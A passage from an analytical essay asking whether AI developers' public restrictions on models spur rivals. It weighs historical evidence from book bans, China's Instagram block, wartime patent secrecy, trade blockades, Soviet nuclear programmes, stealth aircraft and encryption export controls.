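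Most of these experiments measured how much people wanted the scarce item itself, not their willingness to accept another brand, which is what a rival needs.

### Book bans and attention

American libraries provide a more realistic test of the attention effect. Since 2021, school districts and public libraries have removed many books, often about race, gender or sexuality. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) tracked library loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022, focusing on the 25 most frequently banned titles.

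Because loans of any book rise and fall for many reasons, the researchers compared the banned titles with 349 others that had similar loans beforehand. For example, if monthly loans of a banned title rose from 100 to 130 after its first ban, while loans of the comparison books rose from 100 to 116, the researchers would attribute the difference between 116 and 130, a rise of 12%, to the ban. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if loans of both groups would have followed the same trend without the ban. The researchers therefore checked whether they had done so in the months before it, and repeated the analysis with other comparison books.

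Loans of the banned books rose by 12% on average. They rose by 11.2% even in states without bans, which suggests that national publicity caused much of the increase. The increase came entirely from books by lesser-known authors, and it was larger for titles that got a lot of attention on Twitter. Data from Seattle's libraries suggest that some of the new readers were children, whom the bans were supposed to protect.

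These were all local bans, however. A pupil whose school removed a book could usually still get it from a public library or a shop, so the ban gave the book national publicity while making it slightly harder to get in a few places. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their results don't show what a federal ban would do. A laboratory's decision to keep a model to itself is much closer to a federal ban, because people who become curious about the model can't get it elsewhere.

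The 25 titles are also the most likely to show an effect. The research covered 468 banned books, and about 80% appeared only in mass bans of eight or more books, which drew less coverage per title. Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* reports little effect on state and national interest in the targeted books, judging partly by Google searches. Both findings can be true if a few bans make the news and most go unnoticed. The same is probably true of AI, where developers constantly impose limits by country, age or type of request, and only a few become news.

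The result for lesser-known authors also suggests that publicity has the most effect when people know little about its subject. OpenAI and Anthropic are already famous, so few people would first hear of either company through news that it is holding back a model, but they can still learn about an unfamiliar capability that way.

A 12% rise in demand would also change few investment decisions. A restriction that raised expected revenue by 12% would change a rival's decision only if the rival had otherwise expected to recover between 89% and 100% of its costs. To bring many rivals into a market, the attention effect would have to be much larger than the one book bans produced, or change rivals' beliefs about whether a capability is possible.

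### China's block on Instagram

A restriction can also change behaviour without increasing interest in what it restricts. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied the effects of the Chinese government's decision to block Instagram on September 29, 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Chinese users could still reach the site through a virtual private network (VPN), which connects to the internet through a computer abroad. Few people in China had used one before the block.

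The researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. In this sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% kept posting. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. The researchers roughly estimate that 8 to 16 million people bypassed the block to keep using Instagram.

Once they had a VPN, these people could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. Twitter sign-ups in China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the new users followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established ones. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

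The timing and location of the rush to Twitter suggest that the protests didn't cause it. Twitter use in mainland China rose on the day of the Instagram block, not when the protests started, and it didn't jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were happening and Instagram still worked.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want it. Instagram attracted no new users and lost almost half of its existing ones. The rest got VPNs because they were in the habit of using Instagram.

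To illustrate the gateway with invented numbers, suppose getting a VPN takes someone 5 units of time and trouble, Instagram is worth 4 to her, and all the sites that were already blocked are worth 2 together. Before Instagram is blocked, a VPN would bring her only 2, so she doesn't get one. Afterward it would bring her 6, so she gets one and can then visit the older blocked sites with no extra effort. Someone who values Instagram at only 2 would gain just 4 from a VPN, so she gives up Instagram instead, as the other 47% seem to have done.

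The closest equivalent in AI is a company that loses access to a hosted model. To run an open-weight model instead, it needs suitable computers and people to maintain them, which it may not have thought worthwhile while it could pay the leading developer. Once it has made that investment, it can use the open model for other work too, and may keep using it after the developer restores access. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2 when commercial models refused to help analyse a break-in, but we can't tell from the Instagram data whether AI customers stay switched.

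Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when censorship is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace with a permitted one, and people who evade the block are unlikely to be punished. They contrast the Instagram block with that of Google, which the Chinese government slowed for years before fully blocking it in 2014, perhaps to wean users off it. If the comparison holds, a developer who gives months of notice before withdrawing a model should see fewer customers leave in a panic, although the notice also gives them more time to plan a permanent move.

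The second condition works differently for AI. Chinese users needed a VPN because no local service could replace their Instagram contacts. If a restricted AI model has close substitutes already on sale, customers switch easily and learn little that is new, so the restriction mostly moves revenue between existing companies. If it has none, some customers will pay to develop one.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

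During the Second World War the American government imposed the kind of secrecy that critics of public restrictions recommend. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense." Recipients could offer the invention to the government, but couldn't otherwise disclose it without permission, and had no right of appeal. From 1941 violators could be imprisoned for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 orders, including for inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all of them at once on November 30, 1945.

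*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used wartime archives to identify 8,475 of the affected patent applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. It excluded Manhattan Project patents because the government kept them secret after 1945.

Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones is misleading because officials chose important inventions to hide. Patents with a secrecy order later received about 2.6 more citations than others from the same year and field, against an average of 4.6, which could be mistaken for evidence that secrecy helped.

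Gross instead uses the fact that all the orders ended together. Orders delayed patents by about two and a half years for inventors who applied in 1940 and hardly at all for those who applied in 1945. For each application year, Gross compares later citations of secret patents with those of other patents in the same field, then looks at how the gap changes as the period of secrecy gets shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of ordinary patents from each year get cited, compared with 52% of secret patents from 1940 and 60% of those from 1945. Officials' preference for good inventions should raise the citation rates of both secret groups equally, so the 8-point difference between them measures how much the longer secrecy reduced citations.

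This reasoning fails if officials became choosier during the war, but Gross finds little sign of that. The share of formally reviewed applications that they ordered secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, which suggests that, if anything, they became less choosy. He also finds no such pattern when he runs the comparison on applications that officials reviewed but didn't make secret.

Among firms that weren't doing research for the government, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. There was no effect among government contractors, perhaps because they could get permission to share their inventions, or in the sample as a whole. The evidence that secrecy slows later work therefore comes only from the non-contractors, though they were the firms that secrecy cut off most completely. The difference appears in citations by other firms but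 not in firms' citations of their own patents, as one would expect if secrecy worked by keeping information from others.

Secrecy mostly delayed follow-on invention. Patents kept secret only briefly were more likely to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which the field moved on.

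Secrecy also kept products off the market, at least at one company. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. The catalogues can't show whether customers found substitutes.

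Smaller firms without government contracts suffered the most. Those with a high proportion of their patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross can't be sure whether they invented less or merely stopped applying for patents. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, reported that his contractors feared foreign companies would reach world markets before them. Secrecy could therefore slow a country's own firms without restricting their foreign competitors.

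The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross counted how often technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents were used in a large collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents (Gross's examples are "radar", "fission" and "penicillin") were no more common than other new words before 1945, but their use jumped when the orders ended. There was no such jump for words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public.

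This is good evidence that the public didn't hear about the inventions, but weaker evidence that enemies didn't. The government was also classifying its own research and lifted many other restrictions at the end of the war, so the secrecy orders weren't the only cause. Germany also had its own radar, which no American order could have prevented. Secrecy that keeps the public ignorant may do little to slow a rival working on the same problem.

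For an AI company, the closest equivalent to an invention under a secrecy order is a research technique that it uses but never mentions, and Gross's results suggest that keeping it secret would slow others down. But Gross compared secrecy with full publication, since a patent explains how the invention works. A public restriction on a model reveals more than secrecy but less than a patent, so rivals should gain less from the announcement than inventors gained from the patents.

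The secrecy orders also took away inventors' right to profit from their inventions, which is reason enough to leave a field even if nobody learns anything. An AI company that stays silent about a model can still use it privately, perhaps to speed up its own research.

### Cotton and rare earths

A country can also lose access to a product it has been buying from abroad. In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine, and its cheap yarn had limited the growth of French mills. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Réka Juhász studied how the blockade affected those mills.

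Her method depends on smuggling, which still brought British goods to France, but by longer and more expensive routes. Costs rose more in northern France, which had traded directly across the Channel, than in much of the south. Regions where British yarn became much more expensive expanded machine spinning more than other regions did. They still had more machine spinning long after the war, and their industry produced more per head into the second half of the nineteenth century.

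Britain had for decades forbidden the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers, but French mills got the technology anyway. Competition from British yarn held many of them back. The machinery is something like a model's weights, and the yarn is like the answers that a developer sells through an API. A developer who withholds the weights but sells cheap access keeps rivals under the same pressure as the French mills before 1806, and a government that cuts off the access as well removes that pressure. The French case is the best historical support for the idea that a restriction can backfire, and it applies much more to restrictions on selling a product than to restrictions on revealing how to make it.

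Juhász compares regions of France with one another, so her estimates exclude anything that affected all of them equally. The blockade also made raw cotton more expensive, and French buyers paid more for cloth. Her results show that protection moved machine spinning towards some regions, where it stayed, but not that France as a whole caught up with Britain sooner than it would have in peacetime.

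W. Walker Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied how British mills responded when the Civil War cut off supplies from the American South, the source of most of their cotton, in 1861. They turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and was harder to prepare for spinning. Patents soon increased for machines that clean and prepare cotton, the stages where Indian cotton caused the most trouble. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, as expected when it became relatively plentiful, but then recovered to its pre-war level as the new machines made it more useful.

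Hanlon was testing the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory about the direction of invention. When one of two inputs becomes scarce, its price rises, which makes it worth inventing ways to use it better. But manufacturers also use more of the other input, which makes improving that one more worthwhile. Which incentive is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple version of the theory, the balance of technology between the two inputs is proportional to the ratio of their supplies raised to the power σ − 1.

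Suppose the supply of American cotton falls to a quarter of its previous level relative to Indian cotton. If σ is 2, so the two are fairly easy to substitute for each other, technology suited to American cotton also falls to a quarter of its previous level relative to technology suited to Indian cotton, because inventors move to the substitute. If σ is 0.5, so they are poor substitutes, the relative level of technology for American cotton doubles, because getting more out of each bale is now more profitable.

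Hanlon's case matches a high σ, while a low σ fits the case of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and other advanced products. China dominated their production and sharply restricted exports around 2010. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and two colleagues found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in the industries that rely most on rare earths. They used trade and productivity data, along with patents that a language model had sorted by subject. They estimate that manufacturers can't easily replace rare earths with other inputs, which is why much of the invention went into using them more effectively.

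If this theory applies to AI, the response to a restriction should depend on how easily the restricted product can be replaced. Hosted models can replace one another for many tasks, so a customer who loses one should put effort into making the next best one work. Advanced chips are harder to replace, so developers who lose them should try to get more computing out of each chip they have. Studies of Chinese firms under US controls can test this prediction about chips.

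The bursts of invention in both cases do not show that the shortages left buyers better off. British mills put many people out of work during the "cotton famine", and more than a decade after China's restrictions, the rest of the world still depended on China for most of its processed rare earths. Patent counts measure ideas for coping with a shortage. To support the strong claim, the gains from those ideas would have to exceed the losses from the shortage.

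### Where AI models differ

Restricting access to an AI model gives customers a reason to fund a rival, but it can also make the rival harder to build by hindering distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Losing British yarn didn't make French mills harder to build, so the cotton case can't be used to judge which effect is larger. The balance should depend on how much the rival was relying on the model's answers. If a restriction mainly shut out paying customers abroad while a determined rival still got answers through intermediaries, it would encourage customers to fund the rival without preventing distillation.

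Another difference is that Lancashire mills paid the growers and traders of Indian cotton, whereas a company that replaces a restricted model with a free open-weight one may pay only for its own computers. The switch helps the open model's developer through reputation and perhaps sales of related services, but it doesn't provide revenue as the mills' purchases did. Switching to a rival's paid service is closer to the historical cases.

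Expectations about how long the restriction will last probably matter more than any of this. The Napoleonic blockade, the American Civil War and China's export limits on rare earths each lasted for years, long enough for a new mill or machine design to pay for itself. A six-week restriction on an AI model gives nobody time to train a competitor. If customers think the restriction will end soon, most will probably wait. If they think it could return without warning, even a short one may persuade them to pay for an alternative, which they could keep using afterward, as people who had installed a VPN could.

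The famous embargoes are also an unrepresentative sample, because economists who study invention pick episodes that led to an invention or a new industry over blockades that only made a country poorer. The French mills already had access to the basic technology, Lancashire had the world's best textile engineers, and the firms that adapted to the shortage of rare earths were mostly in rich industrial countries. A buyer without engineers, money or a working version of the technology might have gone without. The evidence on substitution is therefore most relevant to large companies and to governments with their own AI industries, and much less relevant to the criminals and small groups that many safety restrictions aim to keep out.

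## Secret weapons and cryptography

Governments have also had to choose whether to announce or keep quiet about nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and codes. Many of the files are now open, so historians can check what officials knew on a given date and often what reasons they gave. They can't measure how much sooner a rival finished than it otherwise would have, because each race happened only once. They also tend to study the dramatic cases and pass over well-kept secrets such as Tacit Blue, an American radar-evading aircraft that flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), the government didn't acknowledge it until 1996.

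### Physicists stop publishing

At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany found that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, the splitting could continue as a chain reaction, which might be used to generate power or to destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results out of print. Under his plan, journals would still accept papers, so authors could prove they were first, but would delay printing them.

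According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard nearly succeeded. By April 1939 leading physicists in Britain and the United States had agreed to go along, some reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and because a news release had wrongly persuaded them that an American team had already published the main result. On April 22 *Nature* printed their estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and two sets of German scientists wrote to their own authorities. Weart concludes that the article set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany. It is the clearest existence proof in the nuclear story, and it came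 from ordinary scientific publishing, not from a restriction.

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American journals kept publishing fission research. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks he and his committee had stopped sensitive American papers from appearing, without government help.

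By then Soviet physicists had learned a good deal from the open literature. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich based their calculation of how much uranium a bomb would need on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in England, who had wondered whether he should publish it. In February 1941 V.A. Maslov, a physicist in Ukraine, urged the Soviet defence minister to start military work on uranium. He acknowledged that the research he relied on was mostly foreign (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

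### Flerov's letter and the spies

In 1940, Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* gives the popular version of what he did next. While serving in the army in 1942, he looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union do the same.

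Flerov did infer the secret from the silence, and he wrote several letters, but Soviet spies had already reported, months earlier, much more than he could infer. In the summer of 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb needed only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and might take two or three years to build. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a spy got the committee's report to Moscow that October and that nobody acted on it.

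Historians differ on why. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was no help. Holloway adds that Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, found the British spies' material suspiciously good. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he feared the reports were a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into expensive and useless research. Zhang's *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (2023), which draws on published Soviet archives, says instead that Beria feared a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally, and so blocked an official's proposal for a commission of scientists to examine the reports.

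The archives also give reason to doubt that spies started the programme. Beria's staff drafted a report to Stalin on foreign atomic research in March 1942, but it was sent to him only on October 6, after his directive of September 28 had ordered work on uranium to resume. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science in the wartime government, had drafted the directive with the physicist Abram Ioffe. According to Zhang, Kaftanov took the matter seriously because in the spring he had obtained a captured German notebook containing calculations for an atomic bomb, and later he received a letter arguing that the West had begun to develop one. Zhang names the letter's author as G. N. Krylov, presumably a slip for G. N. Flerov.

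So Flerov's letter probably did help to restart the work, through Kaftanov, though it is uncertain whether the one addressed to Stalin ever reached him. Flerov's letter was one cause among several. Holloway omits it from his account of the September order and stresses intelligence about German work that reached Stalin by a separate route. In *The Secret of the "Atomic Notebook"*, Builo calls the notebook the "trigger hook" for the Soviet bomb and sets out competing versions of how it turned up. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, also knew something of the foreign research and backed the proposal.

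The lack of American papers on fission alerted Flerov but misled his superiors. From May 1942, Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether foreign work on atomic weapons was real. The Academy replied that it had no information on nuclear physics abroad and thought a weapon unlikely during the war. Flerov noticed the silence because he had worked on fission and expected others to respond to his discovery. The silence was also conspicuous because American physicists had published many papers on fission until 1940. A laboratory that had never published on a subject would not have drawn attention in this way.

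The effort Stalin ordered was also small. The directive asked the Academy to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, who took charge, had 100 people in his laboratory in 1944, including support staff, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. That September he complained to Beria that Soviet work on uranium was still in a "completely unsatisfactory" state. By then he had read thousands of pages of stolen documents, which removed most doubt that a bomb could work but didn't persuade the government to pay for one.

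### After Hiroshima

In May 1945, with Germany defeated, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the Soviet atomic project. Holloway reports that they wanted about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Their request is evidence of what a rival intended before the news of Hiroshima. On August 20, two weeks after an American bomb destroyed the city, Stalin made the project the state's highest priority and put a special committee in charge of it. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, most of them miners, prospectors and builders.

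Stalin already knew that an atomic bomb was possible, so learning this can't have prompted the Soviet crash programme. His agents had described the plutonium bomb in detail and reported that the Americans would test one in July. At the Potsdam conference that month, President Truman told him that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Soviet memoirs describe Stalin saying afterwards that the work would have to go faster, but the programme started only after Hiroshima. The explosion was larger than the Soviet leadership expected, and it showed that the Americans would use the weapon on a city.

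Few effects of a public event on a rival are as well documented as Hiroshima's effect on the Soviet Union, but AI has no close equivalent. Hiroshima was an act of war by a state that Stalin expected to use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement. A company that withholds a model may make competitors fear losing business, and may worry a foreign government if the model is good at hacking, but these fears are much weaker than Stalin's. Hiroshima is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much an announcement can accelerate a rival than to a typical case.

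American officials then followed something like a public restriction. Six days after Hiroshima they published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked, but kept the engineering details secret. They also tried to deny the Soviet Union raw materials. American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to come under Soviet control. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium.

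The denial hurt at first because the Soviet government had hardly looked for uranium and didn't know where it would get enough. Then a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and about 200,000 people eventually mined uranium in Eastern Europe. Groves had underestimated how much uranium a determined government could find.

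Stalin's scientists had first promised a bomb for 1947 but tested it in August 1949. Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, note that this was four years after the American bombs, which came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Production problems caused the delay, including a reactor that engineers had to shut down for a year. Stolen designs helped the Soviet scientists, and Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved about a year, but they work at the institute Kurchatov founded and have some reason to credit its scientists.

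### The hydrogen bomb

On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. His announcement is a closer parallel to a company's press release, since it revealed a plan but nothing about how to carry it out.

Soviet scientists had known of the idea for years. In 1946 some of them judged it feasible, and in 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied details of an American design. The government set up two groups to study the problem. One of them, which included Andrei Sakharov, never saw Fuchs's material, and Sakharov devised his own design. In the summer of 1949 a conference of the leading physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria, who was preoccupied with the first fission test, did nothing.

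Then Truman's announcement made the front pages. Beria asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees and forwarded them to Stalin, who signed them on about February 24. Beria's covering letter argued that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that the enemy was going to have one. This is almost all the support a case history can offer for the strong claim. The proposal had already been made and was waiting for the fission test, but nothing happened for half a year after that test, and Beria gave the American decision as his reason for reviving it.

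The time the announcement saved is much harder to estimate. The scientists already had a promising design and the fission bomb was finished, so Beria would probably have returned to the recommendation before long. The announcement may have brought the decision forward by months, but the project did not produce its first test until August 1953. By then the United States had tested a device about 25 times as powerful.

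That American test, in November 1952, had a different effect. The Soviet government didn't know how powerful it was and wasn't even sure that it had involved fusion, so it gave the test only limited attention. In the spring of 1954 the Americans tested more large bombs in the Pacific. By then Soviet aircraft had begun to collect radioactive dust, and analysis of it left no doubt that the bombs used fusion. Holloway thinks that these tests pushed Soviet physicists towards the two-stage design that they tested in November 1955. The physicists don't seem to have worked out the design from the dust, but they took the power of the American bombs as a sign that something like it existed. The 1952 and 1954 tests are about the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison, because the same country ran both and its rival responded differently depending on how much it could find out.

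### The graphite measurement

Secrecy seems to have worked best when it applied to a single number. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to split uranium, without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a cheap form of carbon, suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but kept it secret because George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to.

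German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They chose heavy water, a rare form of water, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans would have learned from the published number that their experiment had gone wrong, which they had no other easy way to discover. He notes that French and British scientists also preferred heavy water, and that Soviet scientists didn't at first take carbon seriously, so the measurement could have redirected all of them.

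The historian Mark Walker has argued that the Germans' error mattered much less. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities such as boron could explain the bad result. In Walker's account, German army officials understood that very pure graphite would work but thought it too expensive, while heavy water was available from a plant in occupied Norway. If so, they would have learned little from Fermi's number. The choice of moderator also wasn't the only obstacle. In 1942, when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked how much money the project needed, Werner Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious. Better graphite might have given Germany a working reactor during the war, but a bomb also required an industry that Germany's leaders never chose to build.

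Even on Walker's account, the secret did not harm the Americans, since the Germans had no sign that anybody was hiding a figure for carbon. An AI company could benefit in the same way from not revealing which of several training methods works, if competitors have tried the right one badly.

### Stealth aircraft

Mahnken, a strategist who has worked at the Pentagon, distinguishes three ways of developing a weapon. In a standard programme, the government announces the weapon when it starts work, and rivals watch it take shape. In a classified programme, it hides the weapon, or its important features, and decides later when to reveal them. With selective disclosure, it reveals something to provoke a reaction, such as spending on defences against it. The government may even reveal a technology it has abandoned, in the hope that a rival will waste money on it. Beria suspected the British of something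 like this in 1941, but their secret reports were genuine.

The B-1 bomber was a standard programme. The Soviet Union knew roughly what the aircraft would do and invested in radar and interceptors against low-flying aircraft. The B-1 also influenced the design of the Tu-160, a Soviet bomber that resembles it. Stealth aircraft, which reflect so little radar that air defences struggle to find them, were developed in a classified programme, but the secret came out gradually.

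| Date | What became public | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–77 | Press reports that companies were competing to design such an aircraft, and then that one had flown | The shape and the test results |
| August 1980 | Defense Secretary Harold Brown's statement that the new technology "alters the military balance significantly" | The F-117 attack aircraft, then under development |
| October 1983 | Drawings and speculation, much of it wrong | That the F-117 was in service |
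| June 1986 | The total cost of the B-2 stealth bomber | Its shape and performance |
| November 1988 | The F-117 and the B-2 themselves | Detailed performance |

Brown's announcement had little to do with influencing the Soviet Union. The Carter administration had cancelled the B-1, an election was approaching, and the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide. The announcement shocked the programme's managers. Mahnken (2021), in a shorter *Selective Disclosure*, nevertheless treats the unveiling of the two aircraft as part of a long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. It may have had that effect, but the fuller history gives domestic politics as a reason for the 1980 timing, and the Reagan administration delayed the 1988 unveiling until after that year's election. Someone judging an AI company's announcement should look for similar pressures, such as an upcoming share sale,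 before assuming that it was aimed at competitors.

After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8% a year to buy new radars, missiles and interceptors. The F-117 may not explain the increase, since the Soviet Union already spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence and also faced the revived B-1 and new cruise missiles. The spending can't have been a reaction to the F-117's unveiling, because the aircraft was still officially secret. Most of the money went on countering American aircraft rather than copying stealth.

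Nobody has shown that the announcement brought a Soviet stealth aircraft closer. In 1984 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had had no stealth programme in the 1970s, and that if it had started one since, it probably couldn't deploy an aircraft before the 1990s. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable for at least a decade. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could finish carrying out its plans, and Russia's first stealth fighter entered service only in 2020.

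The theory behind stealth was partly Soviet. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated, and an engineer at Lockheed used it to design an aircraft. The Soviet Union didn't need an announcement to learn the principle. It lacked the computers, materials and testing ranges, and Brown's statement supplied none of them. This fits Green and Long's argument that a state loses little by revealing a capability its adversary will be slow to counter.

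Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the B-2, and the design still leaked. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer had sold information on the plane's radar to the Soviet Union. An AI company that announces a model but hides its weights takes on a similar burden, because spies learn from the announcement where to look.

### A secret discovery in cryptography

The history of cryptography offers both a long silence and a public attempt to restrain research, only a few years apart.

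With a traditional cipher, the sender and the receiver must share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another that unlocks it. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical one. His colleagues looked for three years without success. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method used two large prime numbers, which are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

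GCHQ did not disclose its discoveries until December 1997, long after others had published them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published an equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same system as Cocks, now known as RSA. GCHQ's silence had therefore kept Cocks's method from the public for less than four years. Work on the security of computer networks had led both groups to the same problem, without any hint from GCHQ.

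This is a rough measure of what secrecy can achieve when several groups share the same tools and motives. It also shows that an existence proof does not guarantee a quick solution, since Ellis's colleagues knew for certain that a solution existed and still needed three years and a newcomer to find it. Britain gave up the credit and any commercial lead it might have had, and made little use of the idea.

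### Open attempts to restrain researchers

American officials began to object to academic cryptography only after Diffie and Hellman had published. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that sharing cryptographic research with foreigners might break the laws on arms exports. He wrote as a private citizen, but the press soon found out where he worked. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be more vulnerable than he would be if they were prosecuted.

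In 1978 the government went further and placed secrecy orders, like those it had used on wartime patents, on a cipher by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. The inventors went to the newspapers, and officials lifted both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked researchers for a dialogue. From 1981 some sent the agency papers for voluntary review, but most publication went on as before. An annual academic conference on cryptography started the same year.

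The sequence of events gives little support to the idea that the agency's threats caused the field to grow. Martin Gardner described the RSA system in his *Scientific American* column in August 1977, before the press had reported Meyer's letter. MIT had promised a copy of the RSA paper to anyone who wrote in, and thousands of people did, but worry about the law led MIT to hold back the copies for several months. The dispute gave the researchers publicity and made it politically harder to silence them, but people were already interested in their work.

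### Export controls on encryption

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad while allowing it at home. Each additional bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For much of the decade, American companies could freely export mass-market software with keys of only 40 bits. Netscape sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave foreigners a 40-bit version. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version in eight days with spare computer time.

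Foreign companies had a reason to fill the gap, and they could do so because the mathematics was available in libraries. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote SSLeay, free software that implemented Netscape's security system at full strength. It later became OpenSSL, which much of the internet still uses, including in the United States. A German company, Brokat, sold banks an add-on that gave the weakened American browsers strong encryption.

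In June 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University reported in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* that it had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A December 1997 survey had found 656 from 29 countries, so the total had risen by 23% in a year and a half. Only 167 of the 805 used one of the stronger ciphers that the team listed.

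The count became a standard argument against the controls, but it is weaker evidence than people have assumed. The internet was growing quickly, and foreign companies would have written encryption software for their own customers whatever Washington did. Nobody estimated how many products they would have made without the controls. The list also gives a product with a handful of users the same weight as one with millions. One member of the team worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software and stood to gain from looser rules. The advertisements the team collected are better evidence that foreign products were replacing American ones. Foreign sellers told customers that American products came with red tape and might be weak because of the export rules, so the restriction was helping them to sell.

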